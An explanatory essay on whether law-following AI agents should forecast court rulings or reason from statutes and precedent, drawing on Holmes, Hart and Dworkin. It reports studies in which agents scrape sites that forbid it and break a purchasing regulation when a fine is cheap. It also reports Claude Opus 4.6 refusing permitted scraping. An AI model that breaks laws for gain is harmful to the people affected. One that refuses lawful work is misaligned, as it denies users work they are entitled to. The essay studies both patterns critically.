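# Should a law-following AI predict court rulings or reason from legal doctrine?

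## How an AI agent could decide what the law requires

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An AI agent can send messages, move money, run software, or approve or reject an application without a person approving each step. To follow the law, the agent needs a way to tell what the law requires, which is often unclear. It could forecast what a court would rule, or it could reason from statutes and earlier decisions, as a judge is supposed to. The forecasting approach goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described law as a prediction of what courts will do. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart became the best-known critic of that view.

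### The proposal

Cullen O'Keefe, who now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, first described the idea of law-following AI informally in 2022 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, developed the idea into a policy proposal. It argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents and, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, require developers to build agents that fulfill those duties.

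The proposal starts from loyal agents, which do what their users ask and serve their interests. Loyalty alone doesn't settle what an agent does when its user would profit from a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent with no further constraint an "AI henchman". A henchman can still be cautious, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo. Such an agent is a penalty-minimising agent, meaning that it weighs the chance of punishment against the gain from an act. A recurring worry is that an agent that predicts court rulings will become one.

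AI agents that carry out unlawful orders would be most dangerous in government. The threat of prosecution helps deter human officials from carrying out such orders, but it does not deter software, and immunity rules shield the state from many lawsuits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine agents at the US tax authority that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of a decision to do so. They want the government to prove that its agents follow the law before it deploys them in coercive work such as surveillance or prosecution. They hold no strong view about agents deployed by private users.

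O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, prefer law to ethics as a constraint on AI agents, partly because democratic legislatures make law, and partly because it comes from a short list of recognised sources and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. Courts run those procedures, which is one reason why predicting their rulings seems like a natural way to decide what the law requires.

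Under this proposal, an agent need not obey every law equally strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues care far more about murder and the constitution than about jaywalking, and they would let an agent take some legal risk. The word "illegal" also needs defining, because the law currently imposes duties on persons and an AI system is not one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, describes two solutions. An agent's act could count as illegal if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, or legislators could give agents duties of their own, which O'Keefe favours. This is less of a problem when an agent acts for a public body, because the law already binds that body.

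Experiments suggest that agents do not follow the law by default. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by telling them to scrape (copy by automated means) the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid it in their terms of service or in their instructions to crawlers. Given only that instruction, five of the six almost never respected the ban, and the sixth did so 11% of the time. With the terms pasted into the prompt, three agents respected the ban more than 70% of the time. When told to ignore the terms, Claude Opus 4.6 also failed to work out what the law requires, because it refused for nearly every site, including 99.7% of those that forbid scraping and 98.5% of 269 that do not.

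Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put twelve models in charge of purchasing at a simulated company. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for large orders. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was 2,400 dollars, the same amount a violation saved. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, but did not change for five models. Violations rarely resulted from ignorance of the rule, which appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of violations across all the experiments.

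Both experiments tested whether an agent would follow plain rules. Even an agent fully willing to obey would need a way to decide what unclear rules require. It could ask a lawyer, and sometimes it should, but asking every time would lose much of the efficiency that makes agents attractive. So the agent has to do most of its own legal thinking. O'Keefe and colleagues list forecasting and independent legal reasoning as possible methods but don't choose between them. They add that outsiders must be able to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

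### Statutes, precedents, holdings and doctrine

A statute is a written law that a legislature has passed. Its words are general because no legislature can list every case in advance, so somebody has to decide whether they cover a situation the drafters did not foresee.

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts treat as authority. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. An appellate court, which reviews the rulings of lower courts, therefore settles the law for many people besides the parties to the case. A precedent remains in force until a higher court overrules it.

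A court's holding is its answer to the legal question it had to resolve to decide the case. The holding binds later courts, while passing remarks carry less weight. Suppose a court rules for a tenant whose landlord changed the locks without notice. Lawyers can read the holding narrowly, as a rule about locks, or broadly, as a rule about forcing tenants out. A later case about a landlord who shut off the heating may depend on which reading is better.

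Doctrine is the body of rules and tests that courts and scholars have built by reading statutes and holdings together. It also includes accepted methods of interpretation, which can lead to different answers. A textualist keeps to the meaning of a statute's words, while a purposivist gives more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. An engineer who wants an AI to reason from doctrine therefore has to decide how it should interpret the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) treat this as a design decision, like choosing which country's law the system should follow.

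### Two methods that usually agree

A doctrinal agent works out for itself what the law requires from statutes, precedents and accepted methods of interpretation, and acts on reasons that could justify a ruling. A ruling-predicting agent treats an act as lawful if a court hearing the case would probably uphold it, whether or not anyone will sue. The penalty-minimising agent differs because it treats a low chance of being sued as a reason to go ahead.

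Predicting court rulings and reasoning from doctrine usually give the same answer. If a statute allows thirty days for an appeal, with no exceptions, and someone appeals on day forty-five, the appeal is late under the doctrine, and a forecaster would expect a court to hold it late. The methods tend to agree because judges work from the same statutes and precedents as an agent reasoning from doctrine, so those texts are good evidence of what judges will do. New rulings also become precedents that the agent then reasons from.

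It is harder to say how often the law is this clear. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) call the evidence thin in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. Judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard. Economic models of litigation suggest the opposite, because parties who can both predict the outcome should settle, leaving courts with the uncertain cases. Fischman showed in 2021 that dissent rates do not reveal the share of easy cases in appellate courts, so the many unanimous or nearly unanimous US Supreme Court decisions reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) do not confirm the judges' account. Even if the economists are right about courts, an agent's daily work should be easier than a judge's, because it includes the clear cases that never reach a court.

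The dispute between prediction and doctrine concerns the remaining cases, where the likely ruling differs from the best reading of the law because of the judges' sympathies or something else outside the legal sources.

### Outcome prediction and the majority baseline

An outcome-prediction model is a program that takes a description of a case and predicts how it will end. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, built several for the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Each model took a few words naming the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short summary of the facts, and labelled the outcome as win, loss or other. The models the researchers trained learned from some 32,000 claims with known outcomes, and were tested on 1,128 more that experts had labelled by hand.

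Lera and colleagues gave their model more information. Using 102,721 American civil cases, at each new filing they used the record so far to estimate the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model drew on the text of the filings, the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases, and the past results of the judge and the law firms involved. Those past results may improve a forecast, but no lawyer could cite a judge's record as a reason the plaintiff ought to win.

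Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. If 77% of a court's cases end the same way, a program can score 77% by ignoring the facts and always guessing that outcome. The accuracy from always guessing the most common outcome is called the majority baseline, and a model shows skill only to the extent that it beats this baseline. In the tribunal data, claimants lost 48.8% of claims, won 39.5% and met some other outcome in 11.7%, so the baseline is 48.8%. In the American civil cases, plaintiffs lost 44%, settled 34% and won 22%. Lera and colleagues got 61% of their forecasts right, well above the baseline of roughly 44%. That baseline is approximate because they made a forecast at every filing, while the shares count each case once.

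Watson and colleagues report macro-F1, a score that is harder to inflate by guessing. It rates a model on each outcome separately, then averages the ratings with equal weight. Each rating combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual instances it found. Given how often each outcome occurred at the tribunal, a program that always answered "loss" would have an accuracy of 48.8% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.22 out of 1, because it would score zero on the other two outcomes.

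A probability is more informative than a bare guess. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 65 of every 100 cases given a 65% probability turn out as forecast. Probabilities also help a user see when to rely on the model. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95 to 97% of the time. An agent that predicts rulings would need to know how reliable its prediction is in the case at hand, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

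A model can also score well because the text it is given reveals the outcome. Researchers seldom have the papers that the parties filed before the decision, so they often use text from the judgment itself, which the judge wrote knowing the result. Watson and colleagues trained one model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give the outcome away, such as "respondents failed to", and it still beat human experts working from the same short summaries. When they removed those phrases before training, performance dropped only slightly, so the models had also found some genuine signal. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, and only 12 actually did so, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024).

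Even an honest forecast of a ruling comes without reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in the workshop proceedings that predicting judgments is a crucial task for law-following AI but not enough on its own, because explanation matters so much in law. A person who loses a benefit can contest a reason much more easily than a percentage.

### An invented example: the benefits payment

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a benefits agency tells its AI agent to stop a $1,000 payment to a claimant. An appellate precedent and the best reading of the statute both forbid this. But if the claimant sued, the current judges would uphold the agency's decision with probability 65% and rule for the claimant with probability 35%. Only 2% of claimants sue, and each case the agency loses costs it $6,000.

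## The case for prediction: Holmes and his successors

Holmes wanted lawyers to look for figures like the 65% in the benefits example. In January 1897, as a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, he gave a speech at Boston University's law school. The *Harvard Law Review* printed it as *The Path of the Law*, and it became one of the most cited articles in American law.

### Holmes's account of law

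In *The Path of the Law*, Holmes argues that people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk having judges use the power of the state against them. To study law is therefore to study prediction, with statutes, treatises and reports of past cases as the materials. Holmes thinks prediction also explains which facts lawyers mention. A lawyer describing a contract leaves out that the client wore a white hat when he made it, because the lawyer expects the court to act the same way regardless.

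Holmes defines law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He treats a legal duty as a prediction that a person who does or fails to do something will suffer for it by order of a court. He asks his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about its material consequences. The bad man wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he is interested in what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not in axioms or deductions. Holmes denies that this is cynicism, and he calls the law a record of a people's moral life. But he thinks that words such as "duty" and "malice" carry moral meanings that mislead lawyers about their legal effect, and that the bad man's viewpoint removes those meanings.

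Holmes's best-known example is contract. He argued that under the common law, the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that a court will order damages for a breach, "and nothing else". Most people would say instead that someone who signs a contract has a duty to do what it requires. Suppose a baker promises a café a hundred loaves, then sells them to a hotel that offers a better price. A court will make him pay the café for its loss, and on Holmes's account his duty to deliver meant only that. Holmes allowed an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court will order someone to act and jail them if they refuse. He also left criminal law out of the discussion.

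Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, restates the example as a point about the form of legal rules. Holmes reads contract law as "keep your promise or pay compensation", while most people read it as "keep your promise". Luban objects that courts don't treat obeying and paying as equally good. They sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the loss, and many of the largest awards took away exactly the profit the defendant had hoped to make by paying instead of obeying. A good forecaster would expect such awards, so Holmes's own method counts against his reading of contract law.

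Holmes also doubted that logic explains how judges decide. He thought they weigh competing policies, often without realizing it, even when their opinions read like deductions. So he expected the lawyer of the future to be a "man of statistics" and a master of economics.

### The legal realists and the comparison with machine learning

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s built on that doubt. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), a set of lectures, Karl Llewellyn told new law students that the law is what officials do about disputes, and he included sheriffs, clerks and jailers among those officials. He later admitted that this was only part of the truth. His wider definition would be a poor guide for an AI agent that works for a benefits agency, because the agency's own practice would count as law and the agent would have no outside standard to obey. Holmes's focus on courts avoids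 this problem.

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, went further in *Law and the Modern Mind*, also from 1930. He argued that until a court decides a particular person's situation, no law exists on it, and lawyers can only guess what the court will decide. He later stressed that trials are hard to predict even when the rules are clear, because nobody knows in advance which witnesses a judge or jury will believe. An agent that predicts rulings therefore has to predict how courts will find the facts as well as how they will interpret the law.

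Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, defended the prediction theory from the 1970s onwards and asked in 1977 whether computers could and should replace judges. He measured legal certainty by how confidently a lawyer can predict an official decision, so the law on a point is least certain when the odds are even. By that measure the law in the benefits example is rather uncertain, because the forecast is only 65%. A lawyer who reasons from doctrine would instead say that the law is clear and that the judges will probably get it wrong.

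*On the path to AI* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) compares Holmes's break with earlier legal thought to the rise of machine learning. A traditional computer program follows steps that a programmer wrote down, much as the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wanted law students to reason by something like mathematical proof. A machine-learning system finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Grant and Wischik argue that Holmes made the same move from deduction to induction when he looked for law in past decisions.

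The comparison helps explain why the prediction theory appeals to people who build outcome-prediction models. Grant and Wischik accept that an analogy between fields more than a century apart has limits. It concerns how people reach conclusions and doesn't settle whether a predicted ruling is the law. An engineer who uses machine learning also doesn't have to agree with Holmes. A language model learns from patterns in text, but it can write an argument from a statute and its precedents as readily as it can give a probability.

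### Separating the claims about prediction

People who defend prediction often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is Holmes's definition of law as nothing but predictions of what courts will do. The second is that a good forecast is the best evidence of what the law is, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. The third is that an AI agent should act on forecasts because deferring to the courts is safer than trusting its own reading of the law. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second, or doubt both and still accept the third.

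In the benefits example, these claims lead to different reasoning. If law is only prediction, the agent needs to consider only the 65%. The precedent matters only through its influence on the judges, which the forecast already includes. If a forecast is evidence, the agent must weigh it against the precedent and the statute, and the 65% is weak evidence of what the law requires once the agent knows that the judges' sympathies explain it. If the claim is only about how agents should act, the agent could accept that the law forbids stopping the payment and stop it anyway, because a court would let it. That is odd behavior for a law-following AI, and a defender of prediction has to explain why it is acceptable.

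The claim about the nature of law is the hardest to defend. Hart and others objected that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict her own ruling. Luban made this objection in four earlier publications, but he came to think that it doesn't apply to Holmes's theory, in which judges predict where later judges will take the law and can be wrong. He still rejects the theory because Holmes also wanted judges to work out what would be good for society, which is different from predicting which side will win. The case for building AI agents that predict rulings doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it can rest on the claim about how agents should act.

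### Why an AI agent might act on forecasts

Courts have the authority to end a dispute. Two lawyers can argue for years about a statute, but once the highest court has ruled, both have to follow its ruling. An AI agent has no such authority. Nobody elected or appointed it, and if it acts against the ruling it expects, it substitutes its own judgment for the court's. The case for prediction gets stronger as the number of agents grows, because agents from different developers may read a vague statute in different ways, whereas agents that forecast the same court's ruling are at least trying to predict the same thing.

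The weak point in this argument is that the authority belongs to rulings courts have actually made, while a forecast concerns a ruling that no court has made and perhaps none will be asked to make. In the benefits example, the forecast goes against an existing appellate precedent, so respect for the authority of courts would seem to favour following the precedent. The argument works better where the higher courts have left a question open.

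Engineers can also score forecasts. Once the courts have ruled, anyone can count how many rulings a model predicted correctly and check whether its probabilities were well calibrated. Doctrinal arguments can't be checked this way, because experts disagree about which reading of a statute is best, and a grader may reward the argument that sounds most persuasive. Scoring covers only disputes that reach a judgment, and a model could score well by relying on something that correlates with the outcome rather than on the law. Even so, the scores would give a developer some evidence to show a regulator that an agent is reliable.

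Prediction should also keep an agent from acting on eccentric readings of the law. Some Americans argue, at length and with many citations, that wages are not income and that nobody owes tax on them. Courts have repeatedly rejected this argument. An agent that reasons for itself could accept it one plausible step at a time and end up helping its user evade tax, while a forecaster would give it almost no chance in court. This protection matters because users who want something illegal done have an incentive to supply the agent with clever legal theories. Prediction should also reduce excessive caution. In ScrapeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to scrape some sites that had no ban on scraping, and an agent that asked whether a court would object might have gone ahead.

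The same restraint would stop an agent from acting on a sound reading of the law that the courts have not yet accepted. Human lawyers sometimes change the law by arguing for such readings in court. An agent could still help a lawyer write a brief that does this, since arguing for a new reading is lawful even when acting on it might not be.

Finally, prediction would spare developers from having to choose between textualism and purposivism, a choice on which judges themselves disagree. A forecast already reflects whichever method the judges on the court are likely to use.

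### The bad man as a robot

Some writers think that companies will build machines that reason like Holmes's bad man whether or not anyone recommends it. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) imagines five teenagers chasing a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Where the company must pay for every injury its car causes, five victims cost more than one, so a company that wants to maximise profit will have the car swerve. Suppose instead that victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident get no compensation. The company would then owe the teenagers nothing and would have the car drive into them. The two situations are morally the same and differ only in the liability rule. Casey concludes that people who dislike what such machines do should change the law's incentives, because appeals to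 the engineers' ethics will have little effect when profit is at stake.

Casey is predicting what companies will do, and he doesn't argue that a car of this kind respects the law. His second case is also uncertain, because common-law courts generally don't let a victim's carelessness excuse deliberate harm, and a judge might well apply that rule to a company that had decided in advance to hit the teenagers. So even a machine that only minimises liability needs to predict how courts would rule on its own conduct.

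Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, explain why engineers may produce Holmes's bad man without meaning to. A programmer can treat a red light as an absolute ban or as a risk, with a small chance of a fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash. The ban fails when the car has to run the light to escape an oncoming truck. Human drivers understand that the rule has exceptions, but the programmer can't list them all in advance. Lemley and Casey therefore expect most robots to weigh risks against gains, and so to run the light whenever the gain is large enough. They add that fines deter a robot only if its designers program it to take them into account.

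An agent that predicts rulings can avoid this choice between bans and prices. It could run the light to escape the truck if it predicted that a court would excuse a driver who did the same. It would still stop if the passenger were merely late for a meeting, however small the fine. Prediction lets the agent handle exceptions that nobody listed without treating the law as a set of prices. Lemley and Casey wrote before language models could do much of this legal analysis.

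### Two calculations on the benefits payment

The benefits example shows the difference between weighing penalties and predicting rulings. A penalty-minimising agent multiplies the chance that the claimant sues, the chance that the agency then loses, and the cost of losing, which gives 0.02 × 0.35 × $6,000 = $42. Stopping the payment saves $1,000, so the agent stops it. The precedent barely affects this result, because even if the claimant were certain to win in court, the expected cost would rise only to $120.

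A ruling-predicting agent ignores the $1,000, the $6,000 and the 2%. It estimates a 65% chance that a court would uphold the agency's decision. If it needs only a better-than-even chance, it stops the payment too. Both agents act against the precedent, but for different reasons, and they reach different decisions when the numbers change.

| Version of the example | Penalty-minimising agent | Ruling-predicting agent |
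|---|---|---|
| 2% of claimants sue, and a claimant who sues has a 35% chance of winning | Expected cost $42, so it stops the payment | 65% chance that a court would uphold the decision, so it stops the payment |
| 2% of claimants sue, and a claimant who sues is certain to win | Expected cost $120, so it stops the payment | No chance that a court would uphold the decision, so it keeps paying |
| Every claimant sues, with a 35% chance of winning | Expected cost $2,100, so it keeps paying | 65% chance that a court would uphold the decision, so it stops the payment |

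Even when a claimant would be certain to win, the penalty-minimising agent knowingly breaks the law because few people sue. The ruling-predicting agent does not, which is the main reason to distinguish the two designs.

Holmes's bad man differs slightly from both. As Luban reads him, he asks his lawyer what a court would do if someone sued him, and never asks how likely a lawsuit is. The ruling-predicting agent asks the same question, but the bad man still treats whatever the court would order as a price. In the original example, he would compare an expected loss of $2,100 (0.35 × $6,000) with the $1,000 saving and keep paying.

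Luban finds this bad man surprisingly law-abiding and inconsistent with Holmes's own description, because a person who cared only about material consequences would want to know the odds of getting caught. Luban imagines a client who asks a tax lawyer what he owes and hears that the authorities pick only 2% of returns for random audits. The lawyer has confused advice on complying with the law with advice on evading it, and a penalty-minimising agent makes the same mistake.

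Luban also argues that the bad man and the prediction theory don't depend on each other. Someone could believe that law is whatever the courts will do and still feel morally bound to obey it. Someone else could care only about consequences and find the courts a poor guide to them, since a judgment that no sheriff enforces does that person no harm. Alschuler's *The Descending Trail* (1997) also lists the bad man and the prediction theory as separate ideas in Holmes. So a developer can build an agent that predicts rulings but doesn't look for chances to break the law without being punished. A system that can estimate the 65% can probably estimate the 2% too, so the developer does have to keep the odds of a lawsuit out of the decision.

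Holmes defined a duty by what a court will do to the person who breaks it. Taken literally, this definition would give an AI agent no duties, because an agent has no money to lose and cannot go to jail. But *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent's conduct can still comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status. For Holmes's definition to apply to an agent, the prediction would therefore have to be about the act, for instance whether a court would uphold the agency's decision to stop the payment.

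Holmes also gives no figure for how probable a favourable ruling must be. An agent that required a 90% chance before stopping the payment would keep paying the claimant, which would avoid the bad result in this example. But a stricter threshold helps only when the agent has a safe alternative. If the law also forbids payments to people who aren't entitled to them, an agent that required 90% for every act might be unable either to stop the payment or to make it. It would need a default, such as leaving the payment in place and asking an official. The threshold could also depend on who would be hurt by a mistake, since a claimant who loses rent money suffers more than an agency that overpays for a month.

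### Do language models take Holmes's view of contract?

Contracts raise a further problem for an agent that predicts rulings, because its designer has to decide which rulings make an act unlawful. If the baker sells the hotel loaves he had promised to the café, a court will order compensation. On Holmes's account, the baker has broken no duty so long as he pays. The American judge Richard Posner developed this view. He described a contract as an option to perform or pay, and denied that a breach is wrongful. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin disagrees, arguing that a deliberate breach overrides the other party's autonomy in a way that money can't repair.

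In *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) collected 158,388 recommendations from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. In each scenario, one party gets a more profitable offer, and damages would fully compensate the other party for a breach. Rizner's summary gives figures for three of the systems when the prompt did not ask them to act as a lawyer. GPT-5 recommended a breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time.

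Every model correctly calculated that a breach would become profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the spread. Including a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for a breach, raised the rate at which models recommended breach by 8.9 percentage points on average, and by 18.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found a similar effect in people, who are more willing to break a contract that contains such a clause. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney had mixed effects. It raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left GPT-5 at 100%.

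The experiment tests only indirectly whether models agree with Holmes, because it measured advice, which can depend on more than a view of what the law requires. Claude Opus 4.1's advice might reflect both the view that damages are the only legal consequence of a breach and the view that people should keep their promises. GPT-5's advice might reflect the view that a breach is a legal wrong, but one worth committing if the damages are low enough. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 systems and may answer differently. The results do show that models can agree on what a breach would cost and still give opposite advice. A designer who wants an agent to act on predicted rulings must therefore also tell it whether an order to pay damages means that the act was illegal.

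## The case for legal reasons: Hart and the doctrinal view

H.L.A. Hart thought that Holmes's picture of law could not explain the difference between a fine and a tax, which can take the same sum from the same person. A fine punishes someone for breaking a rule that people are supposed to follow, while most taxes leave people free to pay and carry on. Holmes's baker, who owes the café either bread or money, is more like the taxpayer.

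Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, distinguished a fine from a tax in the chapter *The Variety of Laws* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He admits that the difference can fade. When inflation shrinks a fine, people may pay it cheerfully and break the rule again, because they no longer take the rule seriously as a standard. He also asks why legal theory should take such an interest in the bad man, when the law matters at least as much to a "puzzled man" who will do what it requires if someone can tell him what that is. Such people apply the rules to themselves, mostly without help from officials, and courts deal with the cases where this fails. A law-following AI is in the puzzled man's position, because its designers have already decided that it should obey.

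### Hart's objections to the prediction theory

Hart's best-known objection, in the book's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, is that a judge who punishes someone takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator could treat the speed limit as a sign that judges will probably fine fast drivers, but that doesn't help a judge decide whether to fine the driver in front of her. If the law were only a forecast of her ruling, she would have nothing to consult except her own inclinations.

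Hart raises a related objection about duties in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. If a gunman demands a victim's money, the victim is obliged to hand it over, in the sense that refusing would be dangerous, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to. Conversely, a man called up for military service still has a duty to report even if he has fled the country or bribed the court and so runs no risk of punishment. If "duty" meant "likely to be punished", it would be a contradiction to say that he has a duty but runs no such risk, and it plainly isn't. Hart grants that duties and punishments usually go together, and that there would be little point in talking about legal duties if courts hardly ever enforced them.

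Rules also give people reasons to criticise those who break them, and a record of regular behaviour leaves those reasons out. In the England of Hart's day, many people went to the cinema every week, and men took off their hats in church. Nobody criticised a person for missing a film, but a man who kept his hat on in church could expect a rebuke. An observer could have recorded both habits and the rebukes, and learned to predict them all accurately. The record would still not show that people thought the rule justified the rebukes.

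The prediction theory also depends on courts, which exist only because rules give certain people authority to decide cases. Without those rules, a judge's decision would be no different from anyone else's opinion. Hart accepts that a careful defender of the theory can concede these rules and apply prediction only to the duties of ordinary people, so this argument defeats only the boldest version, which applies prediction to all law.

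The most useful argument for judging AI agents comes from *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, where Hart compares courts to the official scorer in a game such as cricket. Before the game has a scorer, the players keep count themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once it has one, the scorer's rulings are final, and a player's own count no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so a final ruling can still be wrong. For example, a drunken scorer might record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run would count even though it was a mistake.

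Hart contrasts cricket with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players of that game can only predict the scorer's rulings, and the scorer can never be wrong. In cricket, a player who announces the score applies the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority. Hart thinks courts are like the cricket scorer, in that a highest court's ruling is final but can still misstate the law.

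On Hart's account, law depends on what courts do, though not on any single ruling. The standards that bind judges exist only as long as most judges accept and use them, just as a game would stop being cricket if scorers ignored the scoring rule often enough and the players put up with it. In the benefits example, the current judges could be wrong to uphold the agency, even if there is a 65% chance that they would. But if the courts disregarded the precedent for years and hardly anyone objected, even an agent that reasoned from doctrine would have to conclude that the rule no longer existed.

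### The internal point of view

The spectator in the courtroom lacks what Hart calls the internal point of view. Someone takes this view of a rule by accepting it as a standard for guiding their own conduct and judging other people's. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the idea with a traffic light. An observer who only records behaviour sees a red light as a sign that cars will stop. A more perceptive observer recognises it as a signal for drivers to stop. A driver who takes the internal point of view sees it as a reason to stop.

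A person can take this attitude towards a rule without morally approving of it. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro draws this distinction in a 2006 article, *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, on which O'Keefe and colleagues rely. He describes the internal point of view as "the practical attitude of rule acceptance". A tax inspector may think a tax unfair and still take the internal point of view towards it, if she applies it, pays it herself and treats evasion as a breach.

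The attitude doesn't require conscious thought about the rule either. An experienced chess player moves a bishop diagonally without reciting anything. A baby might push the piece to the same square, but in Hart's account the player is following a rule because she would cite it if someone challenged the move, and would criticise a player who broke it. Hart knows that people can fake this. A judge could decide on a hunch and then pick a rule to justify the decision. Hart thinks evidence about how the judge behaves over time can usually expose the pretence, though never with certainty. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI agent's stated legal reasons explain its conduct faces the same problem, and would have to look beyond a single well-written explanation.

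### What survives the Holmesian replies

A defender of Holmes can answer that he was advising lawyers and their clients, not judges. Hart largely concedes this, writing that the prediction theory can "at best apply" to statements of law by private individuals and their advisers. Luban's version of the reply, in which judges predict what later judges will do, is less convincing as an account of law, because the later judges also need a basis for their decisions. If they too only predict later rulings, nobody ever treats the statute as a reason for a ruling.

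The concession matters here because an AI agent is in the position of a client or adviser, not a judge. The objection about judges therefore gives no direct reason against having the agent forecast rulings. The scorer argument does apply to the agent, because that argument is about the players. When an agent says "the law forbids stopping this payment," it can mean, as a player would, that the rule forbids it, and a mistaken ruling the other way wouldn't make the statement a failed prediction.

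Holmes's defenders also say that the bad man is a device for keeping law and morals apart. Hart reads him in much the same way, and treats the line about prophecies as an exaggerated protest against theories that make law a branch of morality. Hart shared Holmes's aim, and in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) he defended the distinction that Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, the founders of English legal positivism, had drawn between the law as it is and the law as it ought to be. But Hart can draw this distinction without the bad man, because the tax inspector accepts a legal rule that she thinks unjust. This defense therefore explains why Holmes wrote as he did, but gives no reason to keep the prediction theory.

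The argument about duties works against a theory that defines a duty by the risk of punishment, but it is somewhat weaker against an agent that predicts rulings. Such an agent predicts how a court would rule if it heard the case, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the conscript has fled. The bribe would affect its answer, since a bribed court would probably rule in his favour, unless the agent's designer had told it to leave bribery out.

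Hart has a strong case against the claim that law is nothing but prediction, but a much weaker one against using forecasts as evidence or acting on them when the law is unclear. He argues that every general rule has a core of plain cases and an uncertain edge, which he calls its open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never had to weigh quiet against that kind of play. In such cases, Hart says, often all anyone can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest in a note that people may be justified in using the prediction theory to act under legal uncertainty, even if it is false as an account of law.

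In the benefits example, the precedent leaves no such gap for a forecast to fill, and Hart's argument against acting on a forecast is strongest in cases like this.

### Dworkin: law as the best justification of past decisions

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford, agreed that judges don't predict their own rulings but thought Hart had misdescribed what they do. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that the law consists of the principles that best justify a community's past legal decisions. An interpretation has to fit most of those decisions, and if several do, the right one is the one that shows the decisions in the best moral light.

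Dworkin uses the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian* as an example. A woman suffered psychiatric harm after seeing her injured family in hospital about two hours after a car crash. Earlier courts had compensated relatives who suffered such harm at or near the scene. A judge could read those decisions as limited to people who were there, or as protecting anyone whose suffering the careless driver could have foreseen. Both readings fit the precedents, so Dworkin's judge has to ask which better justifies making careless drivers pay.

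Hart would say that the law gave no answer at that point. *The Concept of Law* says that judges choose between competing interests when it is unclear how a rule applies, and Hart maintained this view in a postscript published after his death. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes his statement there that judges "exercise a limited law-creating discretion" in cases the law does not regulate. Dworkin denied that judges have this kind of discretion. He thought that even in a hard case one side nearly always has a legal right to win, and that the judge's job is to find out which.

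For an engineer, the disagreement affects what a doctrinal agent should do when the statute and the precedents leave more than one answer open. On Hart's view, the agent should recognise that there is no existing answer to find, while on Dworkin's it should keep reasoning, using moral judgments as well. Some people prefer law to ethics as a constraint on AI because democratic legislatures make the law. Dworkin's view is awkward for them because, if he is right, the agent can't always work out the law without some ethics of its own.

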